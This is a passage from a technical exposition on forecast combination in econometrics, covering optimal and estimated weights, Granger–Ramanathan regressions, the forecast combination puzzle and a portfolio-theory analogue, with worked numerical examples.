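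The denominator is the variance of $e_1-e_2$, which is positive unless the two forecasts are identical. The second derivative of $V$ is twice this variance, so $w^*$ minimizes $V$.

Suppose the error variances are 1 and 1.44 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviations are 1 and 1.2, so the covariance is 0.6 and the optimal weight on the first forecast is $0.84/1.24$, or 0.677. The table compares this weight with the simple average and with inverse-variance weights, which are proportional to $1/\sigma_1^2$ and $1/\sigma_2^2$ and ignore the covariance. Bates and Granger suggested weights of this kind because covariances are hard to estimate well.

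| Combination | Weight on first forecast | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast alone | 1 | 1.000 |
| Simple average | 0.5 | 0.910 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.590 | 0.880 |
| Optimal weights | 0.677 | 0.871 |

All three combinations are unbiased, but only the last is efficient, meaning that no other weights summing to one give a smaller error variance. The errors of the other two are partly predictable. For example, when the first forecast is one point above the second, the outcome tends to be about 0.18 points above the simple average.

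The differences are small because the variance changes slowly near its minimum. A weight that differs from $w^*$ by $d$ adds only $1.24d^2$ to the variance. Even a forecaster who knew the variances and covariance exactly could reduce the simple average's error variance by only 4 per cent, and error in estimating the weight offsets some or all of that gain.

### Any number of forecasts

With $m$ forecasts, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of their errors, $w$ the vector of weights and $\iota$ a vector of $m$ ones. The task is to minimise $w'\Sigma w$ subject to $\iota'w=1$. The first-order condition is

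$$\Sigma w=c\,\iota$$

for some constant $c$. The entries of $\Sigma w$ are the covariances between the combination's error and each forecast's error, so at the optimum these covariances are all equal. If one were lower than the rest, shifting a little weight towards that forecast would reduce the variance. Solving for $w$ and scaling the weights to sum to one gives

$$w^*=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\iota}{\iota'\Sigma^{-1}\iota},\qquad V^*=\frac{1}{\iota'\Sigma^{-1}\iota}.$$

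In the example, $\Sigma^{-1}\iota$ is $(0.778,\,0.370)$, which sums to 1.148. Dividing by that sum gives weights of 0.677 and 0.323, and the reciprocal of the sum is 0.871, as before.

The combination's minimum error variance can't exceed that of any single forecast, because a combination can give one forecast all the weight. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that the minimum equals a single forecast's error variance only if the covariance between that forecast's error and every other forecast's error also equals that variance. Each of the other errors is then that forecast's error plus uncorrelated noise, so the other forecasts add nothing.

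Inverse-variance weights are optimal when the forecast errors are uncorrelated. When the errors are correlated, these weights can lose precision, and Claeskens and colleagues give a limit on the loss. For two forecasts, the combination's error variance is at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the minimum, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. With $\rho=0.5$, the limit is 33 per cent above the minimum, and the error variance in the example is 1 per cent above it. If the correlation rises to 0.9 and the variances of the two forecasts' errors stay the same, the combination's error variance is 1.11, which is 14 per cent above the minimum and higher than that of the first forecast alone.

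### When are equal weights exactly optimal?

With equal weights, the covariance between the combination's error and forecast $i$'s error is the sum of row $i$ of $\Sigma$, divided by $m$. These covariances must all be equal at the optimum, so the simple average is optimal if and only if every row of $\Sigma$ has the same sum. Elliott (2011) derives this condition in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* and argues that a great many covariance matrices satisfy it.

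For two forecasts, the row sums of the covariance matrix are $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_{12}$ and $\sigma_2^2+\sigma_{12}$, so equal weights are optimal exactly when the variances are equal. The lecture notes *COMBINATION OF FORECASTS* stress that this holds whatever the covariance. In the running example the sums are 1.6 and 2.04, so equal weights are not optimal.

With three or more forecasts, the variances can differ. Consider

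$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5&0.7\\0.5&1.2&0.5\\0.7&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row sums to 2.2, so weights of one third are optimal. The second forecast is less accurate than the others, but its errors are less correlated with theirs, which exactly offsets its lower accuracy.

Clemen and Winkler (1986) observe that a simple average treats the forecasts as exchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes one from another. Exchangeable forecasts have equal variances and equal covariances, so they meet Elliott's condition, which is much weaker than exchangeability. Elliott also points out that the gain from optimal weights must be small for any covariance matrix close to one with equal row sums.

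### When do optimal weights turn negative?

The formula for $w^*$ gives a negative weight when $\sigma_{12}>\sigma_2^2$, or equivalently $\rho>\sigma_2/\sigma_1$. Only the less accurate of the two forecasts can receive a negative weight. In the example, the second forecast's weight becomes negative once the correlation exceeds $1/1.2$, or about 0.83.

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain why a negative weight can help. When errors are highly correlated, both forecasts usually miss on the same side, and the less accurate one usually misses by more. The gap between them then indicates which way to correct the better forecast. With a correlation of 0.9, the weights in the example are 1.29 and −0.29, so forecasts of 2.0 and 1.5 combine to 2.14, which is outside their range.

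The benefit can be large if the covariances are known. Radchenko and colleagues give an example with three forecasts whose error variances are 1, 3 and 5 and whose correlations are all 0.9. The optimal weights are about 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4, and they give an error variance of 0.46, compared with 1 for the best single forecast and 2.57 for the simple average.

But these weights are very sensitive to the correlation. In the two-forecast example, raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 changes the second weight from −0.29 to −0.88. Correlations this high are common among real forecasters. Elliott studied 1,229 pairs of forecasters of American GDP in the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1980 onwards. The most common correlation between their errors was close to 1, and only one pair had a negative correlation. Most pairs also had similar error variances. Many practitioners set negative weights to zero,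 which can only raise the error variance when $\Sigma$ is known but often helps when the weights are estimates.

### Biased forecasts

If the weights sum to one and the individual forecasts have average errors $b_1$ and $b_2$, the combination has an average error of $wb_1+(1-w)b_2$. Suppose the first forecast is 0.4 points too low on average and the second is 0.2 points too low. Any weights between zero and one leave the combination between 0.2 and 0.4 points too low on average. Weights of −1 and 2 would remove the bias, but with the example's variances and correlation they give an error variance of 4.36, five times the minimum.

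Adding a constant is a better remedy. Elliott writes the MSE of a combination with constant $w_0$ and weights that sum to one as

$$(w'b-w_0)^2+w'\Sigma w,$$

where $b$ is the vector of average errors and $\Sigma$ measures variation around those averages. The best constant is the combination's own average error, which makes the first term zero. The best weights are the same as for unbiased forecasts.

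### The three Granger–Ramanathan regressions

Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, obtained weights by regressing past outcomes on past forecasts. They compared three versions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A (free weights):}\quad & y=w_1f_1+\dots+w_mf_m+\varepsilon\\
\text{B (weights sum to one):}\quad & \text{the same, with } w_1+\dots+w_m=1\\
\text{C (free weights and a constant):}\quad & y=w_0+w_1f_1+\dots+w_mf_m+\varepsilon
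\end{aligned}$$

Version B reproduces the Bates–Granger weights. With two forecasts, subtracting $f_2$ from both sides gives $y-f_2=w(f_1-f_2)+\varepsilon$, a regression of $e_2$ on $e_2-e_1$. When the forecasts are unbiased, its population slope is exactly $w^*$.

The other versions can do better because they don't require the weights to sum to one. Suppose inflation averages 2 per cent with a variance of 3, and the errors in the two-forecast example are independent of inflation. Both forecasts are unbiased but too extreme. In Mincer and Zarnowitz's regression of outcomes on forecasts, the first forecast would have a slope of 0.75. The table gives the best possible coefficients for each version, calculated from these assumptions rather than estimated from data.

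| Version | Constant | Weights | Average error | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: free weights | none | 0.602, 0.287 | 0.22 | 0.775 |
| B: weights sum to one | none | 0.677, 0.323 | 0 | 0.871 |
| C: free weights and a constant | 0.45 | 0.525, 0.250 | 0 | 0.675 |

Version C pulls extreme forecasts towards the usual inflation rate of 2 per cent, which B can't do. Version A can pull them only towards zero. This lowers the MSE but leaves the combination 0.22 points too low on average, even though both forecasts are unbiased. In general, the error of a combination without a constant is

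$$\sum_i w_ie_i+\Big(1-\sum_i w_i\Big)y,$$

so when the weights do not sum to one, part of the outcome itself enters the error. If the outcome is correlated over time, as inflation is, the errors generally will be too. Francis Diebold raised this objection to free weights in 1988.

Granger and Ramanathan concluded that version C is best. In their test on forecasts of quarterly hog prices, C was more accurate than weights that sum to one, both within the sample and outside it. But its advantage depends on the past average remaining relevant. If average inflation in the example rose from 2 to 8 per cent and the forecasts rose with it, B would still be unbiased, but C with its old coefficients would be 1.35 points too low on average. Wang and colleagues report similar warnings from later work that users of the unrestricted regression must consider whether the series is stable, whether the errors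 are correlated over time and whether the forecasts are nearly collinear.

### Why the in-sample ranking says little

On the data used to fit them, C always has the smallest sum of squared errors and B the largest, though ties are possible. Any coefficients allowed in B are also allowed in A, and any allowed in A are also allowed in C, so removing restrictions cannot worsen the least-squares fit.

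Suppose that, for the forecaster with five institutions and twenty outcomes, the true weights sum to one, the true constant is zero and the regression errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Version B has four free numbers to estimate, A has five and C has six. With $k$ estimated numbers, the expected in-sample MSE is $\sigma^2(1-k/20)$, which is $0.80\sigma^2$ for B, $0.75\sigma^2$ for A and $0.70\sigma^2$ for C. A and C therefore appear more accurate than B, even though their additional freedom has no value here. The constant in C also makes the in-sample errors sum to exactly zero whatever the data, but this does not guarantee that the next error will average zero.

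Elliott used GDP data to test estimated weights on later outcomes. For each of 9,015 groups of three forecasters, he estimated optimal weights on the first two thirds of their shared record. Within that period, these weights necessarily beat the simple average, often by a large percentage, but in the remaining third the simple average was more accurate in more than half of the groups. The groups overlap heavily, so they are far from 9,015 independent tests, but the in-sample advantage was clearly a poor predictor of accuracy on new outcomes.

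### What the constraints do

Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) study restrictions on the weights in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. They find that tighter restrictions generally increase bias and reduce variance. In their analysis, Version C has no bias, and weights that are non-negative and sum to one have the most bias. The variance of the combined forecast is highest for C, lower for A and lower still for B.

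Weights that sum to one keep a combination of unbiased forecasts unbiased overall, but they increase bias as Zou and colleagues measure it, given the particular forecasts made on an occasion. In the inflation example, if the quantities are normally distributed and both forecasts are 6 per cent, the expected outcome is 5.1 per cent, so B is 0.9 points too high. If both are −2 per cent, B is 0.9 points too low. These errors cancel over time, so B is unbiased overall, but it is inefficient in Satopää's sense because it does not equal the expected outcome given the forecasts.

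Weights that sum to one can still be very large, such as 30 and −29. Requiring them to be non-negative as well keeps the combination between the lowest and highest forecasts, but also tends to discard forecasts. In 16 simulated settings, Zou and colleagues found that least squares with both restrictions set between 40 and 89 per cent of the weights to zero.

In those simulations, the restrictions improved accuracy in some settings but not in others. In one setting, the predictors were normally distributed and uncorrelated, and each forecast used a different group of them, so the best combination added the forecasts together, with weights near one, instead of averaging them. On new data, the combination with unrestricted weights had an MSE of 1.02, compared with 6.18 when the weights had to be non-negative and sum to one.

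In another setting, the predictors had very heavy tails and the forecasts had many predictors in common. The MSE of free weights rose from 7.97 in sample to 483 on new data, while that of the doubly restricted weights went from 48.0 to 28.7. Most of the protection came from requiring the weights to be non-negative, because weights that only had to sum to one still had an MSE of 397 on new data. Each fit used 10,000 observations, but the predictors had infinite variance, so a few extreme values could still dominate the results.

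## What happens to bias and variance when the weights are estimated?

Weights estimated from $T$ past outcomes are random, unlike the fixed weights of the previous section. This randomness can bias a combination of unbiased forecasts and usually increases the variance.

### How unbiased forecasts can give a biased combination

Claeskens and colleagues begin with two unbiased forecasts, $f_1$ and $f_2$, of a fixed number $\mu$. If the first has weight $w$ and the second has $1-w$, the combination is $f_c=f_2+w(f_1-f_2)$. The gap $f_1-f_2$ averages zero, so a fixed $w$ leaves the combination unbiased. When $w$ is random, the average of the product $w(f_1-f_2)$ is the covariance of its two factors, and

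$$E(f_c)=\mu+\operatorname{cov}(w,\,f_1-f_2).$$

The combination is therefore too low on average if the first forecast tends to get more weight when it is the lower of the two. With $m$ forecasts, the bias is the sum of the covariances between each forecast and its own weight. If the outcome is random, the same argument applies to the errors, and the average error of the combination is $\operatorname{cov}(w,e_1-e_2)$.

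Suppose two surveys each count eagles, and each count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10, the number we want to estimate. A Poisson variance equals its mean, so the natural estimate of each count's variance is the count itself. Inverse-variance weighting then gives more weight to the lower count. Counts of 8 and 12 receive weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and combine to 9.6, although their simple average is 10. The combination averages 9.5 over all possible counts, which is 0.5 too low. Its MSE is 5.7, compared with 5 for the simple average.

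The bias disappears if the weights are independent of the forecasts, because the covariance is then zero. Rubin and Weisberg (1974) proved this for independent unbiased estimators of one quantity in *The Variance of a Linear Combination of Independent Estimators Using Estimated Weights*. The bias also disappears in forecasting if the weights come only from past errors and the next errors are independent of those. This is no longer guaranteed if someone fits both the forecasting model and the weights to the same data. Nor is it guaranteed for year-ahead forecasts made every quarter, because successive errors cover overlapping periods and are correlated. Claeskens and colleagues expect weights and forecasts to be correlated in most applications.

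But dependence alone does not always produce bias. Suppose the errors are jointly normal with mean zero, and possibly correlated over time. Reversing the sign of every error, past and future, gives a history that is just as likely. The estimated variances and covariances stay the same, so the weights do too, but $e_1-e_2$ changes sign. The two histories therefore cancel in the average of $w(e_1-e_2)$, and the bias is zero. This explains why Claeskens and colleagues found negligible bias in their simulations, which used normal errors. The eagle counts lack this symmetry, because a low count also has a low estimated variance.

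Adding a constant to the combination can remove any remaining bias. The constant must equal $-\operatorname{cov}(w,f_1-f_2)$ on average, which is 0.5 in the eagle example. This covariance is usually unknown, so the constant must be estimated too. Zou and colleagues find no bias at any $T$ in a regression with a constant and free weights, but they assume that the expected outcome is a constant plus a fixed weighted sum of the forecasts. If the forecaster leaves out a constant that belongs in the regression, the weights partly make up for it, and both the weights and the combination are generally biased.

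### What random weights add to the variance

Let $\bar w$ be the average weight over all the records that might have occurred. The combination's error then has two parts,

$$f_c-\mu=\underbrace{\bar wf_1+(1-\bar w)f_2-\mu}_{A}+\underbrace{(w-\bar w)(f_1-f_2)}_{B}.$$

$A$ is the error the combination would have with its weight fixed at $\bar w$, and $B$ is the effect of the weight's departure from that value. Squaring and averaging gives

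$$\operatorname{MSE}(f_c)=V(\bar w)+2E(AB)+E(B^2),$$

where $V(\bar w)$ is the fixed-weight variance from the previous section. Subtracting the squared bias, $[\operatorname{cov}(w,f_1-f_2)]^2$, gives the variance. Claeskens and colleagues give this result for any number of forecasts. Their separate formula for two forecasts omits the 2 in front of the middle term, but their general formula includes it.

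If the weights are independent of the forecasts, the middle term is zero and the last term is a simple product:

$$\operatorname{var}(f_c)=V(\bar w)+\operatorname{var}(w)\operatorname{var}(f_1-f_2).$$

If $w$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are instead jointly normal, the variance also includes the squared covariance between $w$ and $f_1-f_2$. In both cases, the curve of the combination's variance against the average weight has the same shape as for fixed weights, but lies higher. In general, the middle term can be positive or negative, so random weights sometimes reduce the variance. The middle term can also change which average weight is best.

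In the two-forecast example, where the optimal weight on the first forecast is 0.677, independent weights give the combination an MSE of

$$0.871+1.24\,E(w-0.677)^2 .$$

The simple average has a weight of 0.5, which is 0.177 away from the optimum. An estimated weight therefore has a lower MSE than the simple average only if its root mean squared distance from the optimum is below 0.177. If that distance is more than 0.323, the combination has a higher MSE than the first forecast alone, which cannot happen with the optimal weights.

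### How far does an estimated weight stray?

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to finite-sample error in the weights. They support the common advice to ignore covariances partly with a large-sample approximation to the variance of the weight. One can derive such an approximation from the regression of $e_2$ on $e_2-e_1$, whose slope is the estimated weight. The regression's residual is the error of the optimal combination, with variance $V^*$. The usual large-sample variance of a slope is the residual variance divided by $T$ times the variance of the predictor, which gives

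$$\operatorname{var}(\hat w)\approx\frac{V^*}{T\operatorname{var}(e_1-e_2)}=\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{T(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2)^2}.$$

In the example with twenty outcomes, the standard deviation of the estimated weight is about 0.187, slightly more than the 0.177 between an equal weight and the optimal one. If the errors are independent over time and normal with mean zero, replacing $T$ with $T-2$ makes the formula exact, and the standard deviation is 0.198. Estimates of 0.48 and 0.87 would both be unsurprising. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes the same pattern in Smith and Wallis's results, where the estimated optimal weight is often further from the true optimum than an equal weight is.

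The denominator of the formula shows why covariances cause trouble. When two forecasts make nearly the same errors, $e_1-e_2$ hardly varies, so the record contains little information about how to divide the weight between them. Inverse-variance weights don't have this problem. With normal errors, the corresponding approximation for a weight that ignores the covariance is

$$\operatorname{var}(\hat w_{\text{inv}})\approx\frac{4\sigma_1^4\sigma_2^4(1-\rho^2)}{T(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)^4}.$$

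For two equally accurate forecasts, the variance of the estimated weight that ignores the covariance is $(1-\rho)^2$ times the variance of the estimated optimal weight. The ratio is a quarter when the correlation is 0.5 and one hundredth when it is 0.9. Ignoring the covariance also adds no bias in this case, because the true weight is one half under both methods.

In the running example the accuracies differ, so the inverse-variance weight converges to 0.590 instead of the optimal 0.677. This adds about 0.009 to the MSE at any record length. But with twenty outcomes the weight's standard deviation is only about 0.094. The combination's MSE is then about 0.89, compared with 0.919 for estimated optimal weights and 0.910 for the simple average. Estimated optimal weights have a lower MSE than inverse-variance weights only after about seventy outcomes.

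Smith and Wallis's advice can fail when the forecasts differ in accuracy and their errors are highly correlated. If the correlation in the example rises to 0.9, the optimal weight is 1.29, and inverse-variance weights are far from it. With twenty outcomes, inverse-variance weights give an MSE of about 1.11, compared with 1.03 for estimated optimal weights, which are better from about ten outcomes onward. This calculation assumes that the variances and the correlation remain constant. Wang and colleagues warn that structural changes tend to harm sophisticated combinations more than the simple average. For short records, they recommend either the simple average or weights that ignore covariances.

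Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, summarises the argument for equal weights by saying that their squared bias is smaller than the estimation variance. "Bias" here is the distance between the equal weight and the optimal one, not the forecast's average error.

### The cost of estimating the weights

An estimated weight can vary a lot without increasing the MSE much, because the weight usually varies most when the forecasts hardly differ. Multiplying the approximate variance of the weight by $\operatorname{var}(e_1-e_2)$ gives the increase in MSE, $V^*/T$. The correlation between the errors affects this increase only through $V^*$.

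A similar calculation works for any number of forecasts. Suppose the errors are jointly normal with mean zero and independent from one occasion to the next. Let $x$ be the list of the $m-1$ gaps between the last forecast and each of the others, $x_i=f_i-f_m=e_m-e_i$. Requiring the weights to sum to one turns their estimation into a regression of $e_m$ on these gaps,

$$e_m=w^{*\prime}x+u ,$$

where $w^*$ contains the first $m-1$ optimal weights and $u$ is the error of the optimal combination. At the optimum, $u$ is uncorrelated with every gap, and because the errors are normal it is also independent of them.

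On the next occasion, the error of the estimated combination is $u-x'(\hat w-w^*)$. Let $X$ be the table of past gaps, with one row per occasion. Given this table, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights is $V^*(X'X)^{-1}$, so the expected squared error is

$$V^*\left[1+E\,x'(X'X)^{-1}x\right].$$

For normal errors, the mean of the inverse matrix is known exactly, and the result is

$$V^*\left(1+\frac{m-1}{T-m}\right).$$

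This requires $T$ to be greater than $m$. With five forecasts and five outcomes, a forecaster can still compute the weights, but their MSE is infinite.

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, use the simpler factor $1+(m-1)/T$, which they describe as the best case for least squares. It is exact for an average over the past gaps between forecasts. A new occasion can bring a pattern of disagreement that the record hardly contains, and the weights are least reliable for such patterns. The two factors are close only when $T$ is much larger than $m$.

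| Forecasts, $m$ | Past outcomes, $T$ | $1+(m-1)/(T-m)$ | $1+(m-1)/T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 15 | 20 | 3.80 | 1.70 |

For the forecaster with five institutions and twenty outcomes, estimating the weights therefore raises the MSE to 27 per cent above the optimum, while the simpler factor gives an increase of 20 per cent.

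### The same problem in portfolio theory

An investor who wants the least risky portfolio of $N$ shares faces the same mathematical problem. The portfolio weights must sum to one, and the aim is to minimise $w'\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is now the covariance matrix of the returns. Basak, Jagannathan and Ma (2004), in *A Jackknife Estimator for Tracking Error Variance of Optimal Portfolios*, derive the exact expected variance of a portfolio based on estimated covariances, for returns that are normal and independent over time. On new data it is

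$$V^*\left(1+\frac{N-1}{T-N-1}\right),$$

where $V^*$ is the variance of the best possible portfolio.

The denominator is one smaller than in the forecasting result because the investor also estimates the mean returns and subtracts them before computing the covariances. Kan and Smith (2007), in *The Distribution of the Sample Minimum-Variance Frontier*, show that this leaves the estimated covariance matrix with $T-1$ degrees of freedom instead of $T$. If the means are known to be zero, the matrix keeps all $T$ degrees of freedom and the two results agree.

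A forecaster who is unsure whether the institutions' errors average zero can also subtract each institution's average error before estimating the covariances. With five forecasts and twenty outcomes, estimating the weights then multiplies the error variance by 1.29 instead of 1.27. Adding an estimated constant to the combination to remove any bias multiplies the variance by a further $1+1/T$, for a total factor of 1.35. If the forecasts were already unbiased, the constant only adds error.

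According to Kan and Smith, the variance that the investor sees on the data used to choose the weights averages $(T-N)/T$ times the true minimum, or 75 per cent of it for five shares and twenty observations. If the means are known to be zero, it averages 80 per cent, as in the earlier comparison of the three Granger–Ramanathan regressions. Even if equal weights were optimal for the five institutions, estimated weights would on average appear to reduce the MSE by 20 per cent, but would raise it by 27 per cent on the next outcome.

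The usual degrees-of-freedom correction does not solve this. Dividing the in-sample figure by 0.80 gives an unbiased estimate of $V^*$, the MSE of the optimal weights. The estimated weights have an MSE of $1.27V^*$, so the corrected figure is still 21 per cent too low. Basak and colleagues find that the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample variance is roughly twice the usual correction.

They also compare in-sample and out-of-sample risk for portfolios built from the 200 largest American stocks to track the S&P 500. They estimated the covariances from about 750 daily returns. The standard deviation of the gap between portfolio and index was 0.94 per cent in sample and 1.46 per cent out of sample, so the variance was 2.41 times higher. The exact formulas for independent normal returns give a ratio of only about 1.86. The volatility of real returns changes over time, which may explain some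 of the difference.

### How long must the record be?

Estimated weights beat the simple average when what they save exceeds what they cost. Let $g$ be the proportion by which the simple average's MSE exceeds $V^*$. Under the assumptions behind the exact factor, estimated weights have the lower MSE when

$$\frac{m-1}{T-m}<g,\qquad\text{or}\qquad T>m+\frac{m-1}{g}.$$

In the two-forecast example, $g$ is 4.5 per cent. Estimated weights give an MSE of 0.980 with ten outcomes, 0.919 with twenty and 0.889 with fifty, compared with 0.910 for the simple average. The two MSEs are equal at about 24 outcomes, or six years of quarterly data. With five forecasts and the same $g$, they are equal at about 94 outcomes. With twenty outcomes, estimating five weights lowers the MSE only if the simple average's MSE is more than 27 per cent above the optimum.

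When equal weights are optimal, $g$ is zero and no record is long enough for estimated weights to do better. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) restate Smith and Wallis's result for this case in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. The measured MSE with estimated weights minus that with equal weights is approximately the average squared gap between the two combined forecasts, which cannot be negative.

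Part of every forecaster's error usually comes from events nobody could have predicted. Elliott and Liao separate this shared shock from the forecasters' individual errors. The shock adds the same amount to every variance and covariance, so it changes neither the optimal weights nor the absolute amount by which they reduce the error variance. But it makes the weights harder to estimate. If a shared shock with variance 1 is added to both errors in the example, the optimal weights still reduce the variance by 0.039, while $V^*$ rises from 0.871 to 1.871. The break-even point rises from about 24 outcomes to about 50.

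These thresholds depend on $\Sigma$, which the forecaster doesn't know, and on assumptions that favour estimation. Estimates of $g$ from the same twenty outcomes are usually too high.

In *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that in large samples, to first order, estimating the weights adds neither bias nor variability to a combination's performance. The forecasts they study come from models with estimated parameters, and in the limit all the sampling variability in performance comes from those parameters. They contrast this result with that of Claeskens and colleagues, who find additional bias and variance.

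The two results are compatible because they concern terms of different sizes. Errors in the weights shrink like $1/\sqrt T$, but the MSE is flat near its minimum, so the increase they cause in it depends on their square and shrinks like $1/T$. A first-order analysis keeps only terms of order $1/\sqrt T$, such as the effect of the model parameters on performance, and so omits this increase. With twenty outcomes in the two-forecast example, the omitted increase is 0.048, more than the 0.039 by which the optimal weights could reduce the MSE.

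## What has to grow for the large-sample results to apply?

Smith and Wallis attribute the combination puzzle to "finite-sample" error in the weights, which suggests that the error would vanish in a large enough sample. Claeskens and colleagues ask what would have to go to infinity for it to vanish. It could be the number of forecasts, $m$, but then the number of weights to estimate also goes to infinity. They think the number of past outcomes makes more sense, but would be difficult to analyse. The inflation forecaster's data can grow in both ways, because another year adds outcomes and another institution adds a forecast. These have nearly opposite effects on the estimated weights.

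### More outcomes for the same forecasts

Suppose the forecaster keeps the same five institutions, and the variances and covariances of their errors never change. As $T$ grows, the estimated weights approach the optimal weights. The increase in MSE from estimating the weights, which the previous section gave as $(m-1)/(T-m)$ of the minimum MSE, falls from 27 per cent with twenty outcomes to 0.4 per cent with a thousand. Unless equal weights are optimal, estimated weights eventually beat the simple average.

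Confirming this from data may take a very long record. Frazier and colleagues simulated two forecasts of an autoregressive series, using half of each sample to estimate the combination and half to evaluate it. When the best weight on the first forecast was 0.25, a standard test detected the inferiority of equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. The MSE is so flat near its minimum that moderate differences in weights have little effect on accuracy. In their large-sample analysis, the smallest difference in weights that the test can reliably detect shrinks at the rate $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about sixteen times as much data.

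### More forecasts

Elliott and Liao consider what happens as $m$ grows when the optimal weights are known. In their model, the outcome is $y=\mu+\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the best possible forecast and $\varepsilon$ is the unpredictable shock from the previous section, with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Each forecast is $\mu$ plus that forecaster's own noise. If $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, a combination whose weights sum to one has an MSE of

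$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2+w'\tilde\Sigma w .$$

By their Proposition 3, the simple average and the optimal combination have the same MSE in the limit if the largest eigenvalue of $\tilde\Sigma$ stays below some fixed number $K$ as $m$ grows. This eigenvalue is the largest noise variance a combination can have when its squared weights sum to one. The squared weights of a simple average sum to $1/m$, so its noise variance is at most $K/m$. The optimal combination's noise variance can't be larger than that, so both go to zero and both MSEs approach $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The proposition gives a rate faster than $1/m$, but the proof only establishes the bound $K/m$. With uncorrelated noise of variance 1, the noise variance is exactly $1/m$ under both methods.

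The noise can be correlated as long as the correlation is local. In one example, each forecaster's noise has correlation $\rho$ with the noise of two neighbours and is uncorrelated with everyone else's. The largest eigenvalue of the noise correlation matrix is then at most $1+2\rho$ for any number of forecasters.

The two combinations have the same limit because the shock eventually dominates both MSEs, not because equal weights become optimal. Suppose the noise is uncorrelated, with variance 1 for half of the forecasters and 4 for the other half. The noise variance is $2.5/m$ for the simple average and $1.6/m$ for the optimal combination, so the simple average's is 56 per cent higher for every $m$. But if the shock has variance 1, the simple average's MSE is 7.8 per cent above the optimum with ten forecasts and only 0.9 per cent with a hundred.

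A shared component in the noise violates the eigenvalue condition. If every forecaster relies on the same faulty statistic, for example, each new forecast contains the same mistake and averaging can't remove it. With noise variances of 1 and correlations of 0.5, the noise variance of the simple average never falls below 0.5, and the largest eigenvalue grows linearly with $m$. The shock $\varepsilon$ is also common to all forecast errors, but it doesn't affect the condition because it isn't part of $\tilde\Sigma$.

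If all the variances are equal and all the correlations are equal, the simple average is still optimal even though the condition fails. The simple average and the optimal combination differ in the limit when some forecasters share more noise than others. In Elliott and Liao's worst case for the simple average, a few forecasters have independent noise and the rest make almost identical forecasts. Suppose five independent forecasters have noise variance 1, and the others have correlations of 0.99 with one another and 0.2 with each of the five. The optimal combination weights the five equally and gives the rest zero weight, so its noise variance is 0.2 for any $m$. With a hundred forecasts, the simple average has a noise variance of 0.91, and if the shock has variance 1, its MSE is 59 per cent above the optimum.

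Elliott and Liao consider this case unlikely, because a forecaster would probably notice and ignore near-duplicates. But their evidence from the Survey of Professional Forecasters doesn't fit the eigenvalue condition either. They estimated the noise in forecasts of American GDP by taking an autoregressive model's prediction as $\mu$, and found positive correlations between all pairs of forecasters, most of them high. Errors in the autoregressive model enter everyone's estimated noise, so the true correlations may be lower. But if they are close to the estimates, the largest eigenvalue grows with $m$. The simple average probably does well in that survey because the forecasters are similar to one another, rather than because there are many of them.

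### More forecasts and more outcomes together

If $m$ and $T$ grow in proportion, the MSE added by estimating the weights doesn't vanish. With one forecast for every four outcomes, it approaches a third of the minimum MSE.

| Forecasts, $m$ | Outcomes, $T$ | Increase in MSE from estimating the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 27% |
| 50 | 200 | 33% |
| 500 | 2,000 | 33% |

With one forecast for every two outcomes, the cost approaches 100 per cent. It goes to zero only if $T$ grows faster than $m$.

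Even that may not be enough for estimated weights to beat the simple average, because the possible gain can shrink as $m$ grows. In the example with noise variances of 1 and 4, estimating all the weights by least squares beats the simple average after about 126 outcomes with ten forecasts, but only after about 11,300 with a hundred. The number of outcomes needed grows roughly in proportion to $m^2$. A method that assumed the noise was uncorrelated would need fewer, but the forecaster would have to know that the assumption was correct.

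The gain doesn't vanish in the worst case if the number of independent forecasters grows with $m$. If they are a fraction $c$ of the total and the shock has variance 1, the simple average's MSE exceeds the optimum by about $0.99(1-c)^2$ in the limit. When 80 per cent of forecasters are independent, the excess is 4 per cent. With 200 forecasts, least squares would need more than 5,000 outcomes to beat the simple average, or over 1,200 years of quarterly data.

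When there are more forecasts than outcomes, least squares has no unique solution. Wang and colleagues describe methods that first reduce the forecasts to a few principal components, or group them into clusters and average within each, so the number of weights to estimate need not grow with the number of forecasts.

### Averaging many estimators

A related problem arises when a sample is too large to analyse at once, or when many studies estimate the same quantity. Guerre and Wang (2026), in *Aggregating many estimators using estimated weights*, divide $N$ observations into $G$ groups of roughly equal size $n$, estimate a parameter in each group and average the estimates with estimated weights. Their theory covers parameter estimates rather than forecasts, but it allows the number of estimates to grow.

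They show that the weights and the estimators interact to create bias, as in the earlier eagle-count example, where lower counts received more weight. Averaging more counts doesn't remove that bias. With two counts, the inverse-variance combination is 0.5 too low on average, which is small compared with the simple average's standard error of 2.2. With a hundred, it is more than 1 too low on average, while the simple average's standard error falls to 0.32.

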